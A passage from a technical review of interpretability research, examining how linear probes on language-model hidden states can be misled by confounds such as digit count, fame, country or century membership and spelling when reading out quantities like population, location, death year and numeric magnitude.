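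Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5 percent for real tags and 91.9 percent for random ones, while the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 percent), so selectivity was negative. The description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. Description length ranked the tasks correctly in all ten probe settings they tried on these word vectors, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight.

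The idea carries over to quantities. If the values and the probe's errors are normally distributed, a probe with a held-out R² saves about

½ log₂(1 / (1 − R²))

bits per item compared with guessing the average, which is 1.66 bits at an R² of 0.9. Suppose that one layer supports an R² of 0.9 after 100 people, while another is useless until the probe has seen 500 and then supports the same 0.9. Over 1,000 people, the first layer saves about 1,500 bits and the second about 830. A table of final R² values would show no difference between them.

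However, a short description doesn't rule out confounds. If digit count is the easiest feature to read from a numeral's hidden state, a probe that relies on it will learn quickly and compress well.

### Shuffling within groups

Some recent controls hold a suspected confound fixed and randomise everything else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied individual hidden states from models reasoning step by step into runs where the model had to answer at once. Some of the copied states led to the right answer, and the researchers then trained linear probes to predict which ones would.

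Position was a suspected confound because states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a state was. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate but randomized which questions' states were labeled successful. In a second control, they gave each position one random label to test how well a probe could recover position itself.

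Each probe's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen successful state a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores below are averages over 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Shuffled within position | One random label per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.599 |

A probe can score only slightly above chance from the success rates at each position, so position can't account for most of the real score. All 50 probes, one for each combination of task and model, beat their within-position control.

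*Refit the Probe* (2026) gets a similar effect by shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves the relation between label and position. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, almost exactly the 0.2423 that a probe can reach using position alone, while the real probes reached 1.000.

The same design would work for written numbers, with values shuffled only among numbers of the same digit count so that a probe could still predict the shuffled values from length. With lengths from two to nine digits, the control R² would be about 0.98 instead of 0. A probe that detected only length would also score about 0.98 on the real values, so it would have no selectivity. A probe with a real R² of 0.998 would have a selectivity of only 0.018, but it would explain nine tenths of the variance that length leaves unexplained. Error reduction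 measures that fraction directly, so it is the better measure here. A control function that keeps only the digit count would give much the same comparison.

A shuffle of this kind controls only for the confounds used to group the numbers. Among numbers of equal length, the first digit accounts for nearly all of the remaining variance in the logarithm, so a probe that used only the length and the first digit would pass the test almost as easily as one that used the number's size.

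## People and places: popularity, group membership and correlated attributes

For written numbers, the obvious confound to control for is digit count. Place names have other confounds. A model may have learned plenty about the Turkish city of Akhisar besides its population, such as how often people write about it, which country it is in and how much land it covers. A probe fitted to populations could be detecting any of these instead.

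### A probe that reads only fame

Large cities tend to be famous. Suppose a model's hidden states encode how famous a place is but nothing else related to its population, and fame has a correlation of 0.7 with log population. A probe fitted to log population will then find the direction for fame, and its R² on new places will be 0.7² = 0.49.

Most people who saw that score would conclude that the model represents population at least roughly, and a shuffle test wouldn't correct them.

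Partial correlation exposes the problem. With ŷ for the probe's estimate, y for the true value and z for the suspected confound, it is

r(ŷ, y | z) = [r(ŷ, y) − r(ŷ, z) · r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(ŷ, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)].

The partial correlation is the correlation between ŷ and y after subtracting from each the part that z predicts. If the estimate were an exact multiple of fame, nothing would be left of it, and the formula would give 0/0. Real hidden states are noisier than that, so suppose the estimate correlates 0.95 with fame. Its correlation with log population is then 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The numerator is 0.665 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 0, so the partial correlation is also 0.

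For comparison, a probe with an R² of 0.79, which Heinzerling and Inui reported for population, has a correlation of about 0.89 with log population. If its estimates correlate 0.7 with fame, as the true populations do, its partial correlation with log population, controlling for fame, is (0.89 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.78, so fame could not explain that probe's success.

The control depends on how well fame is measured. Researchers often use Wikipedia page views, but a model learns who is famous from its training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products with how often each occurs in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.76.

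Controlling for page views instead of training counts can therefore mislead. Suppose the hypothetical probe reads the training counts perfectly. If page views are related to population only through the counts, their correlation with log population is 0.76 × 0.7 = 0.53, and the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.54 between the probe's output and log population after controlling for page views. The probe would appear to carry information about population beyond fame, even though it reads only fame.

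The correlation of 0.76 may be inflated, because Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 least-mentioned and 200 most-mentioned entities of each type, and sampling extremes raises a correlation. The average correlation was 0.41 among the most-mentioned entities and 0.10 among the least-mentioned. Some of that drop occurs because a narrow range lowers a correlation, just as it lowers R². For obscure towns, controlling for page views would remove almost none of the information about fame that a model might have learned.

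### Fame inside the model

There is good evidence that language models encode how famous an entity is. Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, gave BERT-Large, an early language model from Google, the first 512 words of each entity's Wikipedia article and averaged the final hidden states. They then trained a simple classifier on these averages to pick which of two entities has more links from other Wikipedia pages. It was right about 93 percent of the time when one entity had at least ten times as many links as the other, and 65 percent of the time when the gap could be any size. Predicting the number of links was harder. The typical error on a log scale was 0.97, compared with 1.15 for guessing the average, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.29.

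The outputs of newer models also correlate with popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the probability that 22 models assign to the names of entities, and found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between those probabilities and page views. When Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo models which of two entities was more popular, the resulting rankings correlated with the entities' counts in the training data at 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

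Facts that appear more often in training are also easier to read out of a model. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to build a linear map that approximates how the model gets from the subject to the answer. They scored the map by how often an edit based on it changed the model's answer to the intended one. Across relations, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occur together in the training text. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, scores were consistently near the maximum for relations whose pairs occurred together more than about 1,000 times on average. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the threshold was about 4,000.

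The answers in that study were names rather than quantities. If its findings also hold for populations, a probe would have little information about obscure places and would estimate most of them to be near the average, whatever their size. Fame would then affect the estimates even if the probe had found a direction that does represent population.

### Tests that control for popularity

Few studies directly test a magnitude probe against popularity. The closest comparisons are by Runge and Hovy, who trained classifiers to pick the more populous of two places. With BERT-Large, the classifier scored 79 percent on random pairs and 76 percent on pairs of the same type, where it could not use the fact that countries are bigger than villages. For area, the scores were 76 and 71 percent.

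Runge and Hovy noticed that the larger place was also the more-linked one in 60 to 70 percent of the pairs, and they suggest that some models may have used this. They didn't rebalance the pairs to test it. Always choosing the more-linked place would score only 60 to 70 percent, so popularity alone can't account for the 76 percent, but popularity combined with another weak clue might. A simpler concern is that BERT-Large was given the opening of the place's Wikipedia article, which may state the population.

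Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, balanced their pairs for popularity, but they tested models' answers rather than what a probe can decode. They asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which of two rivers is longer, which of two cities has more people, and similar questions for ten attributes in all. They selected comparisons so that the more popular entity was the larger exactly half the time, independently of the order of mention, word associations and whether the model's own numerical estimates put the pair in the right order. Models were still around 10 to 25 percent more likely to be right when the more popular entity was the larger.

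The same design would work for probes. In the invented example, the fame-only probe had an R² of 0.49 on ordinary cities. On a test set with the same spread of fame and population but no correlation between them, its R² would be −0.49.

Existing data sets select for fame without controlling for it. Heinzerling and Inui sampled from the most popular tenth of entities, and Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. For historical figures, Gurnee and Tegmark took roughly the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. The 350th most famous person to die in the 1990s is presumably much better known than the 350th from the 990s, so fame probably rises with death year in this data set, and a probe could use fame to help predict death year.

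### Countries and centuries

A probe could also predict an item's value from its group membership alone, an objection Gurnee and Tegmark raised to their own work. Suppose a model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and no other geographical information. A probe can give each country's feature weights equal to the latitude and longitude of that country's centre and add them up. This puts every place at the centre of its country, so the output looks like a map of the world. But the model represents only which country each place is in, and the probe has learned the countries' positions from its training labels.

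To test this, they trained probes with one whole country left out, checked the predicted positions of places in that country, and repeated this for the other countries. They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years in their other data sets. An item's error is the share of all items whose estimates are closer to its true position than its own estimate is, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last three columns below are for Llama 2 70B.

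| Data set | Items | R², Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 70B | Block left out | Error, ordinary split | Error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, death year | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
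| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving out a century hardly affects the estimates for historical figures, which is difficult to explain if the model has only a separate label for each century. Leaving out a country more than doubles the error. The estimated locations of places in the missing country tend to be in the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned geography itself. They concede that features for larger regions or periods could produce the same pattern, since a model without a label for Belgium may still have one for Western Europe.

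### Word associations as a baseline

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this is possible without a language model. Barenholtz used static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors for the words in each place or person's name, then fitted ridge probes to the same data with the same training and test split.

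Predictions from three widely used sets of static embeddings had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years. Longitude can be predicted because the vectors of place names resemble those of other words, many of which correlate with longitude without mentioning it. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue".

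The language models still scored much higher. Some of their advantage could come from identifying which entity a name refers to, because averaging word vectors gives two people called John Smith the same vector. So Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The table covers only items with such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open language model.

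| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², death year | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

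The article vectors predict death years about as well as Llama 2 7B does, as measured by R². A high R² for death years therefore doesn't require any of the processing that a language model does when it reads a name, so the R² alone is weak evidence that the model has built a timeline.

The case is weaker for places. The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² on coordinates, but their median error is twice that of Pythia-2.8B and more than three times that of Llama 2 7B. R² doesn't reflect this difference because it depends so heavily on the largest errors.

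The comparison also favors the article vectors. Each vector is already matched to the right place or person, while a language model has to work out the match from the tokens of the name. The data sets also come from Wikipedia. And the comparison leaves out the 11 percent of places and 37 percent of historical figures that have no article vector, which are harder for the language models too. On those, the R² of Llama 2 7B falls to about 0.70 for coordinates and 0.68 for death years. Barenholtz accepts that the comparison is unequal and treats the article vectors as an existence proof that fixed word associations can be enough once the entity is known.

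Liétard and colleagues also found in 2021 that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were no better than static embeddings at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak results to the small size of those models. Barenholtz's results partly support this explanation, because Llama 2 7B clearly beats the word averages. Averaging the model's input vectors over the tokens of a name gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude, about the same as static embeddings. By layer 24 the R² is 0.88, so the layers in between must add something.

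### A blurred timeline or a set of centuries?

Barenholtz argues that they mostly add better sorting into countries and centuries. Predicting each person's death year as the average for their true century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Predicting each place's coordinates from its true country alone gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within centuries, every representation orders people poorly, with correlations between estimated and true death years of at most 0.14.

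The evidence on centuries is weaker than it looks. The death years span nearly 2,800 years, so differences between centuries make up 99.6 percent of their variance. Even if a model's timeline were perfectly continuous, almost all of any gain in R² would come from placing people in the right century.

The low correlations within centuries also follow from the size of the errors. Death years within a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while an R² of 0.78 on these data means a typical error of about 200 years. Suppose that a probe's errors have nothing to do with where centuries begin and end, and write g for the share of variance that lies between groups. The expected correlation within groups is then

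√[ R²(1 − g) / (R²(1 − g) + 1 − R²) ].

A probe that read only the century would have an expected correlation of 0. The next table compares the formula with Barenholtz's measurements, using g = 0.996 for centuries and 0.96 for the latitudes of countries.

| Representation | Death year: R² | Expected within centuries | Measured | Latitude: R² | Expected within countries | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
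| Word2Vec | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

For death years, the measured correlations are almost exactly what a blurred but continuous timeline would produce, so they don't support the idea that the probes read centuries. For latitude, every measured correlation is well below the expected one, so the probes seem to rely partly on which country a place is in. The shortfall is proportionally largest for the static embeddings.

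A probe fitted to the whole world or to all of history also has little reason to learn fine distinctions, because they barely affect its squared error. Researchers who fitted probes to a narrower range found more. Emneby and colleagues kept to twentieth-century births, and their ridge probe's R² of 0.72 implies a correlation of about 0.85 within a single century. Gurnee and Tegmark got 0.80 with the same model, Llama 2 7B, on places within the United States. (The objection about countries then returns as one about states.)

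Barenholtz's data contain a similar result for places. After removing everything in the Llama 2 7B hidden states that country membership could linearly predict, Barenholtz fitted a new probe to what was left. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the worldwide probe. The hidden states therefore hold more detail about location than the worldwide probe uses. For death years, the same procedure raised the correlation within centuries only from 0.12 to 0.13. The order of death years within a century may be readable for people of the twentieth century, about whom there is a great deal of text, but not for most medieval figures.

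Barenholtz also held out larger blocks of data than Gurnee and Tegmark had. When each of five continents was held out in turn, every representation did worse than guessing the average. This is a harsh test, because a probe trained without the Americas has almost no training examples from the western half of the Western Hemisphere and has to extrapolate to those longitudes. When each of five historical periods was held out in turn, the R² was −0.27 for the article vectors, −0.11 for GloVe and 0.19 for Llama 2 7B. The article vectors had matched Llama 2 7B on a random split, so the language model's hidden states seem to be arranged by date in a way that generalizes better to held-out periods.

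Word associations can also bridge a gap in time, though less precisely. When the years from 1600 to 1814 were left out of the training data, the GloVe probe's median error for people who died in that period was 183 years, close to its 174 on a random split. For Llama 2 7B, the error was 97 years with the gap and 101 on a random split. So even an average of word vectors, with no language model involved, contains a rough ordering by date, and a probe can find it without training on every century. On this evidence, "death year" is a reasonable but imprecise label for what the probes read.

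### Birth year or start of career

In Wikidata, a person's birth year has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the year they started working and 0.96 with their death year. The rank correlation between area and population is 0.57. A probe fitted to one of these attributes may be detecting a correlated attribute instead.

*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, by Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, uses partial correlation to find out which. They fitted PLS probes to 1,000 entities for each attribute, then applied them to 402 other people and 777 other places with complete records. For a probe fitted to attribute s and a possible rival t, they computed two numbers:

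- Fidelity is the partial correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values of s, controlling for t.
- Contamination is the partial correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values of t, controlling for s. For this one, they apply the probe to hidden states from questions about t.

A probe that reads only its own attribute has a contamination of about 0. These are the approximate results for Llama 3.1 8B.

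| Probe fitted to | Rival | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of career | Peaks above 0.3 | Below 0.2 |
| Start of career | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |

Even an accurate probe has a low fidelity when two attributes are as similar as birth year and the start of a career. Suppose a probe's estimates correlate 0.9 with birth year and are related to the start of a career only through birth year. Controlling for the start of the career removes 96 percent of the variance in birth year, and the formula gives a fidelity of 0.38. The birth-year probe's fidelity of 0.3 is not far below that.

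The career probe has the opposite pattern. Takagi and colleagues trained it to predict when people's careers started, but its estimates follow birth year more closely, and it predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. They conclude that the model doesn't clearly separate the two attributes. One possible reason is that the model often lacks information about the age at which someone started work. The best a probe could then do is predict birth year plus a couple of decades, so it would end up with a direction for birth year. That wouldn't explain why it beat the birth-year probe, but with 402 people and attributes this closely related, a small lead could be luck.

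The overlap between population and area is also one-sided. The population probe mostly tracks population, while the area probe tracks a mixture of both. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store well-known facts more firmly and that lesser-known attributes become mixed up with them. This would fit if texts mention cities' populations more often than their areas, but Takagi and colleagues didn't count the mentions.

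Naming the attribute in the prompt makes a probe's estimates correlate more strongly with that attribute, but also slightly more with others. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a prompt such as "Texas" with a full question such as "What is the area of Texas?" raised the average correlation between a probe's estimates and its own attribute from 0.74 to 0.82, and the average correlation with other attributes from 0.21 to 0.25.

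The method handles only one rival attribute at a time, a limitation Takagi and colleagues acknowledge. A birth-year probe that passes the test against career start might still be detecting nationality, fame or the period when someone was active. One can control for several rivals by regressing both the probe's estimates and the true values on all of them and correlating the residuals. But when the rivals together predict nearly all the variation in the attribute, as they would for birth year, very little is left to correlate, and small errors in the data can determine the result.

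### The wrong label on a working direction

Because of a confound, researchers may have mislabeled a direction, but the model may still use that direction.

Suppose a model can't recall the population of an obscure town, so it guesses based partly on how well known the town is. This is plausible, because the models Lehmann and colleagues tested relied on popularity when comparing sizes. A researcher fits a probe to populations, but the direction it finds represents fame. When the researcher shifts the hidden state along that direction, the model gives a larger population, as predicted. The researcher would be right that the model uses the direction, but would mistake fame for population.

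Conversely, probe directions with the same label can differ in their effect on the model. Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised and ridge probes were both labelled "birth year", but only changes along the ridge direction had much effect on the model's output.

Checking a direction's label requires cases where the usual correlation between the candidate attributes fails, such as a painter who started painting at 70, a famous small town, or a large district with few inhabitants. Researchers can also check what else changes during an intervention. Shifting a hidden state along a direction for birth year alone should leave the model's answer about the person's death year unchanged, while shifting it along a direction for historical period should change both answers. Heinzerling and Inui found that editing one attribute affected answers about others.

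## Written numbers: digit count, spelling and frequency

Larger numbers have more digits, and people write them less often. A direction in the hidden states that correlates with either property will look like a magnitude direction. Numbers close in value also tend to share digits, so a probe could estimate a number's value fairly well by detecting how it is spelled.

### How far digit count goes

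Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the test numbers are spread evenly over m orders of magnitude, and a probe detects only how many digits a number has. Its best estimate is the middle of the range for that length, which is 2.5 for every three-digit number. The errors are spread evenly over one order of magnitude, so their variance is 1/12. The variance of all the logarithms is m²/12, which gives

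R² = 1 − (1/12)/(m²/12) = 1 − 1/m².

The probe gives 100 and 999 the same estimate, and it is typically off by a factor of 1.94 however wide the range is. Its R² still approaches 1 as the range grows. The last column below shows the share of variance in the raw values that digit count explains for the same numbers.

| Orders of magnitude | R² for the logarithm | R² for the raw value |
|---|---|---|
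| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

Digit count explains less of the variance in the raw values because it can't detect differences among the longest numbers, such as 200,000 and 900,000, which are large on that scale. Taking logarithms shrinks these differences and makes every extra digit an equal step, which is exactly the pattern a linear probe can fit. Researchers who fit logarithms therefore need to compare the probe with digit count instead of with zero. The share of the remaining variance that a probe explains is

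1 − m²(1 − R²).

At an R² of 0.99, this is 0.91 over three orders of magnitude, 0.64 over six and only 0.19 over nine.

Zhu and colleagues used equally many numbers of each of nine digit lengths, so digit count alone would give an R² of about 0.99. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, their probe seems to have relied mostly on length, because its estimates for numbers of the same length barely rose with the true value. By layer 10, the estimates were close to the true values. R² was very high at both layers, so it hardly reflected this improvement.

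They also ran a control that holds length fixed. For each addition problem, they drew a random number with as many digits as the two numbers in the question and trained probes to predict it. The probes could use only length to predict this random number. Their errors were consistently larger than those of the probes for the numbers in the question, so the hidden states contain more than length. The first digit alone could account for much of the difference.

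To test the effect of length, AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced numbers with random strings of letters that had the same length in tokens. They treated each string as a number in base 26 and fitted one-component PLS probes to both the numbers and the strings. R² was 0.67 to 0.81 for numbers and 0.44 to 0.63 for letters, which they take as evidence that models treat numbers differently. These R² values are hard to compare because base-26 values have a different spread. The rank correlations between estimates and targets were 0.78 to 0.96 for numbers and 0.81 to 0.93 for letters, and in three of the six models the letters did at least as well. A probe can therefore reach a high rank correlation on meaningless strings, presumably because a longer string nearly always has a higher value.

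Models themselves can also learn to use length. *xVal* (2023) describes a model trained on temperature data in which the length of a number's encoding varied with its size. The model performed poorly overall, but it very accurately identified whether a number was positive and whether its absolute value was above 0.1 or 1, because encoding length indicated both.

### Comparing distances instead of fitting a probe

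Cacioli's main analysis of 26 numbers between 1 and 1000 used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't fit a probe at all.

For every pair of numbers (325 pairs here), RSA compares the measured distance between their hidden states with the distance each hypothesis predicts. The distance between a and b should increase with |log a − log b| if the model arranges numbers by their logarithms, and with |a − b| if it arranges them by raw value. The score is the rank correlation between the measured and predicted distances. Pairs that share a number aren't independent, so Cacioli tested significance by shuffling the 26 numbers' labels 10,000 times and recalculating the correlation each time.

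In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 for raw ones. Digit count could still account for this result, because it explains 86 percent of the variance in the logarithms of these 26 numbers. A model that arranged numbers by digit count alone would also produce distances that correlate well with the logarithmic prediction.

Cacioli therefore entered log magnitude and digit count into one regression. Log magnitude explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in the distances that digit count left unexplained, and digit count explained 8 to 15 percent of the variation that log magnitude left unexplained (these shares are partial R² values). Digit count affects the distances, but it is not the main influence.

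In the regression, the log magnitude term also captures the effect of anything that correlates with it among numbers of the same length, including the first digit. RSA also compares whole hidden states, so it can support the claim that size affects how a model arranges numbers, but it doesn't show that any particular direction encodes size.

A second control tested whether hidden states could reflect the number of tokens, since longer numbers may split into more of them. Cacioli's single-token check changed the fit in Llama 3 by only 0.006. But 25 of the 26 numbers are already single tokens in that model, so the check could hardly have changed much if it simply dropped the one exception. The result from Mistral 7B is more informative, because that model splits all 26 numbers into several tokens and still has the same logarithmic arrangement.

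### Common numbers and rare ones

Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1000 in 500,000 web documents. Their frequency falls roughly as a power law,

f(n) ∝ n^(−0.77), so log f(n) ≈ constant − 0.77 log n.

If the law held exactly, a direction for log frequency would, when reversed, also be a perfect direction for log magnitude. No one could then tell the two apart from these numbers alone, either with a probe or by comparing distances.

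Cacioli tested the frequency explanation on 26 nouns whose probabilities in the model matched those of the numbers (rank correlation 0.89). If models arranged words by frequency, these nouns should have formed a similar line. But the distances between them correlated at only 0.04 to 0.17 with their differences in frequency rank, compared with 0.41 to 0.66 with their differences in meaning.

This makes frequency a less likely explanation, but nouns are an imperfect comparison because they differ in meaning far more than numbers do. Those differences could hide an effect of frequency that would be visible among numbers. A more direct test would use pairs in which the larger number is more common. People write 100 much more often than 97, for example, so a direction that tracks frequency should place 100 closer to the small numbers than 97.

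Frequency may affect how much a number's hidden state varies from sentence to sentence. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured this variation for the same 26 numbers and found that it was greater for more common numbers, with a rank correlation of about 0.84, perhaps because they occur in more kinds of text. The variation also fell as the numbers got larger, three to five times as steeply along the main magnitude axis as in other directions. But smaller numbers also tend to be more common, so the correlation can't show whether frequency or size is responsible. Each estimate also comes from only five sentences.

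### Jumps at 10 and 100

If digit count affects hidden states separately from size, the states should jump between 9 and 10 and again between 99 and 100. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for these jumps in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, using one set of numbers from 4 to 20 and another from 70 to 130. For each set, Cacioli compared a purely logarithmic prediction with one that adds a constant when the two numbers in a pair have different digit counts.

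The prediction with the jump fitted better in every model, at every middle and late layer chosen for the analysis. Around 10, whether a pair straddled the boundary explained an extra 5 to 27 percent of the variance in distances, depending on the model. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step nearby. At 15, where the digit count doesn't change, the step was about average, and adding a jump made the fit worse.

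The effect was much larger at 100.

| Model | Logarithm only | Logarithm plus jump at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, before instruction training | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.18 | 0.58 |

These are each model's highest rank correlations with the measured distances. Between 70 and 130, log magnitude alone predicts the distances poorly, and adding the jump improves the predictions a great deal. This is compatible with log magnitude dominating between 1 and 1000, because size varies by a factor of 1000 over that range but by less than 2 between 70 and 130. A probe used to compare numbers on either side of 100 could be relying largely on digit count, even if its R² over a wide range is very high.

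The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 has both jumps even though it encodes 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each. Cacioli also tested invented words such as "glorp", after giving the model their order. At the position matching 10, the advantage of adding a jump was only 0.004 to 0.017, compared with 0.023 to 0.087 for real numbers. Temperatures showed no jump at the boundary between cold and hot.

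Cacioli concludes that the format of the numerals is enough to produce the jumps. That is plausible, but these experiments don't compare different formats of the same number. People may also use numbers above and below 100 differently, as with percentages, and models could learn this from text. Testing number words would help separate these explanations, since going from "nine" to "ten" doesn't add a digit.

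### Numbers that look alike

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The number 100 is much closer in value to 99 than to 200, but turning "100" into "99" takes three edits, while turning it into "200" takes one.

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then predicted the ratings from edit distance and from a logarithmic distance, essentially one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. Each of these numbers is a single token in the models they used, so differences in tokenization could not affect the ratings.

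| Numbers presented as | R², logarithmic distance | R², edit distance | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int(…), which marks an integer | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| str(…), which marks a string | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Telling the model that the inputs are integers reduces the influence of spelling but doesn't remove it. Some of what remains is expected, because numbers of similar size tend to look alike. Logarithmic distance and edit distance correlate at 0.27 for numbers up to 500, so edit distance would have an R² of about 0.07 even if the ratings followed logarithmic distance exactly.

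Ratings show only a model's output, so Marjieh and colleagues also trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states at the end of the prompt. One predicted the logarithmic distance between the two numbers, and the other predicted their edit distance. The first probe's estimates correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The second correlation should have been about 0.24 if the estimates were related to edit distance only through logarithmic distance. The partial correlation between the estimates and edit distance, controlling for logarithmic distance, is 0.39. The edit-distance probe separated the two distances even less well. Its estimates had a partial correlation of 0.48 with logarithmic distance, controlling for edit distance.

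The model was preparing a similarity rating at that point in the prompt, so the mixture may arise when it compares the numbers. A magnitude probe on a single numeral may not mix size and spelling to the same degree. But it could if, as *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports, models encode digits separately, on circles, because this would bring numbers with shared digits closer together.

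Spelling also caused mistakes in a practical question. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target. For a target of 785 parts per million, for example, the options were 685, which shares two digits with the target, and 791, which is closer. Llama 3.1 8B chose the similarly spelled number 37 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11 percent, and GPT-4o 0.02 percent. With five-digit numbers, the error rates were 47, 19 and 0.4 percent.

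### Controls that separate size from form

Using only numbers of the same length removes digit count as a confound. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) used only two-digit numbers and still found single directions in Qwen2.5-7B that follow a number's value and affect which number the model calls larger. But the first digit explains 99 percent of the variance in the values of two-digit numbers, and every pair in the comparison task had different first digits, so a direction that encoded only the first digit would also have passed these tests.

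Model behaviour also depends on the size of numbers when their digit counts are the same. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tested whether a model could tell if the sum of two numbers exceeded a third number with as many digits as the sum. Accuracy fell from 93 to 62 percent as the sum and the third number got closer. A model that compared only first digits would also tend to do worse on close numbers, because those more often share a first digit.

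Changing the notation breaks the link between a number's length and its size but can introduce another shortcut. Yuchi and colleagues took the hidden state at the last character, which in their scientific notation is the exponent (the 2 in 5.7 × 10²), so a probe could identify the order of magnitude from that one digit. Their mixed probe's R² of 0.998 is too high to come from length and exponent alone, but probes trained on one notation transferred poorly to another, as one would expect if they relied heavily on these separate cues.

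Number words contain no digits, and their length is a poor guide to size: "seventy-seven" is longer than "ninety". The evidence so far comes from models' answers instead of probes. When Cacioli asked which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger, Llama 3 8B answered correctly 75 percent of the time when the quantities differed by 5 percent and 89 percent when one was three times the other. The model can evidently compare sizes without matching digits, but this doesn't show that "forty-seven" and "47" lie at the same point along a magnitude direction.

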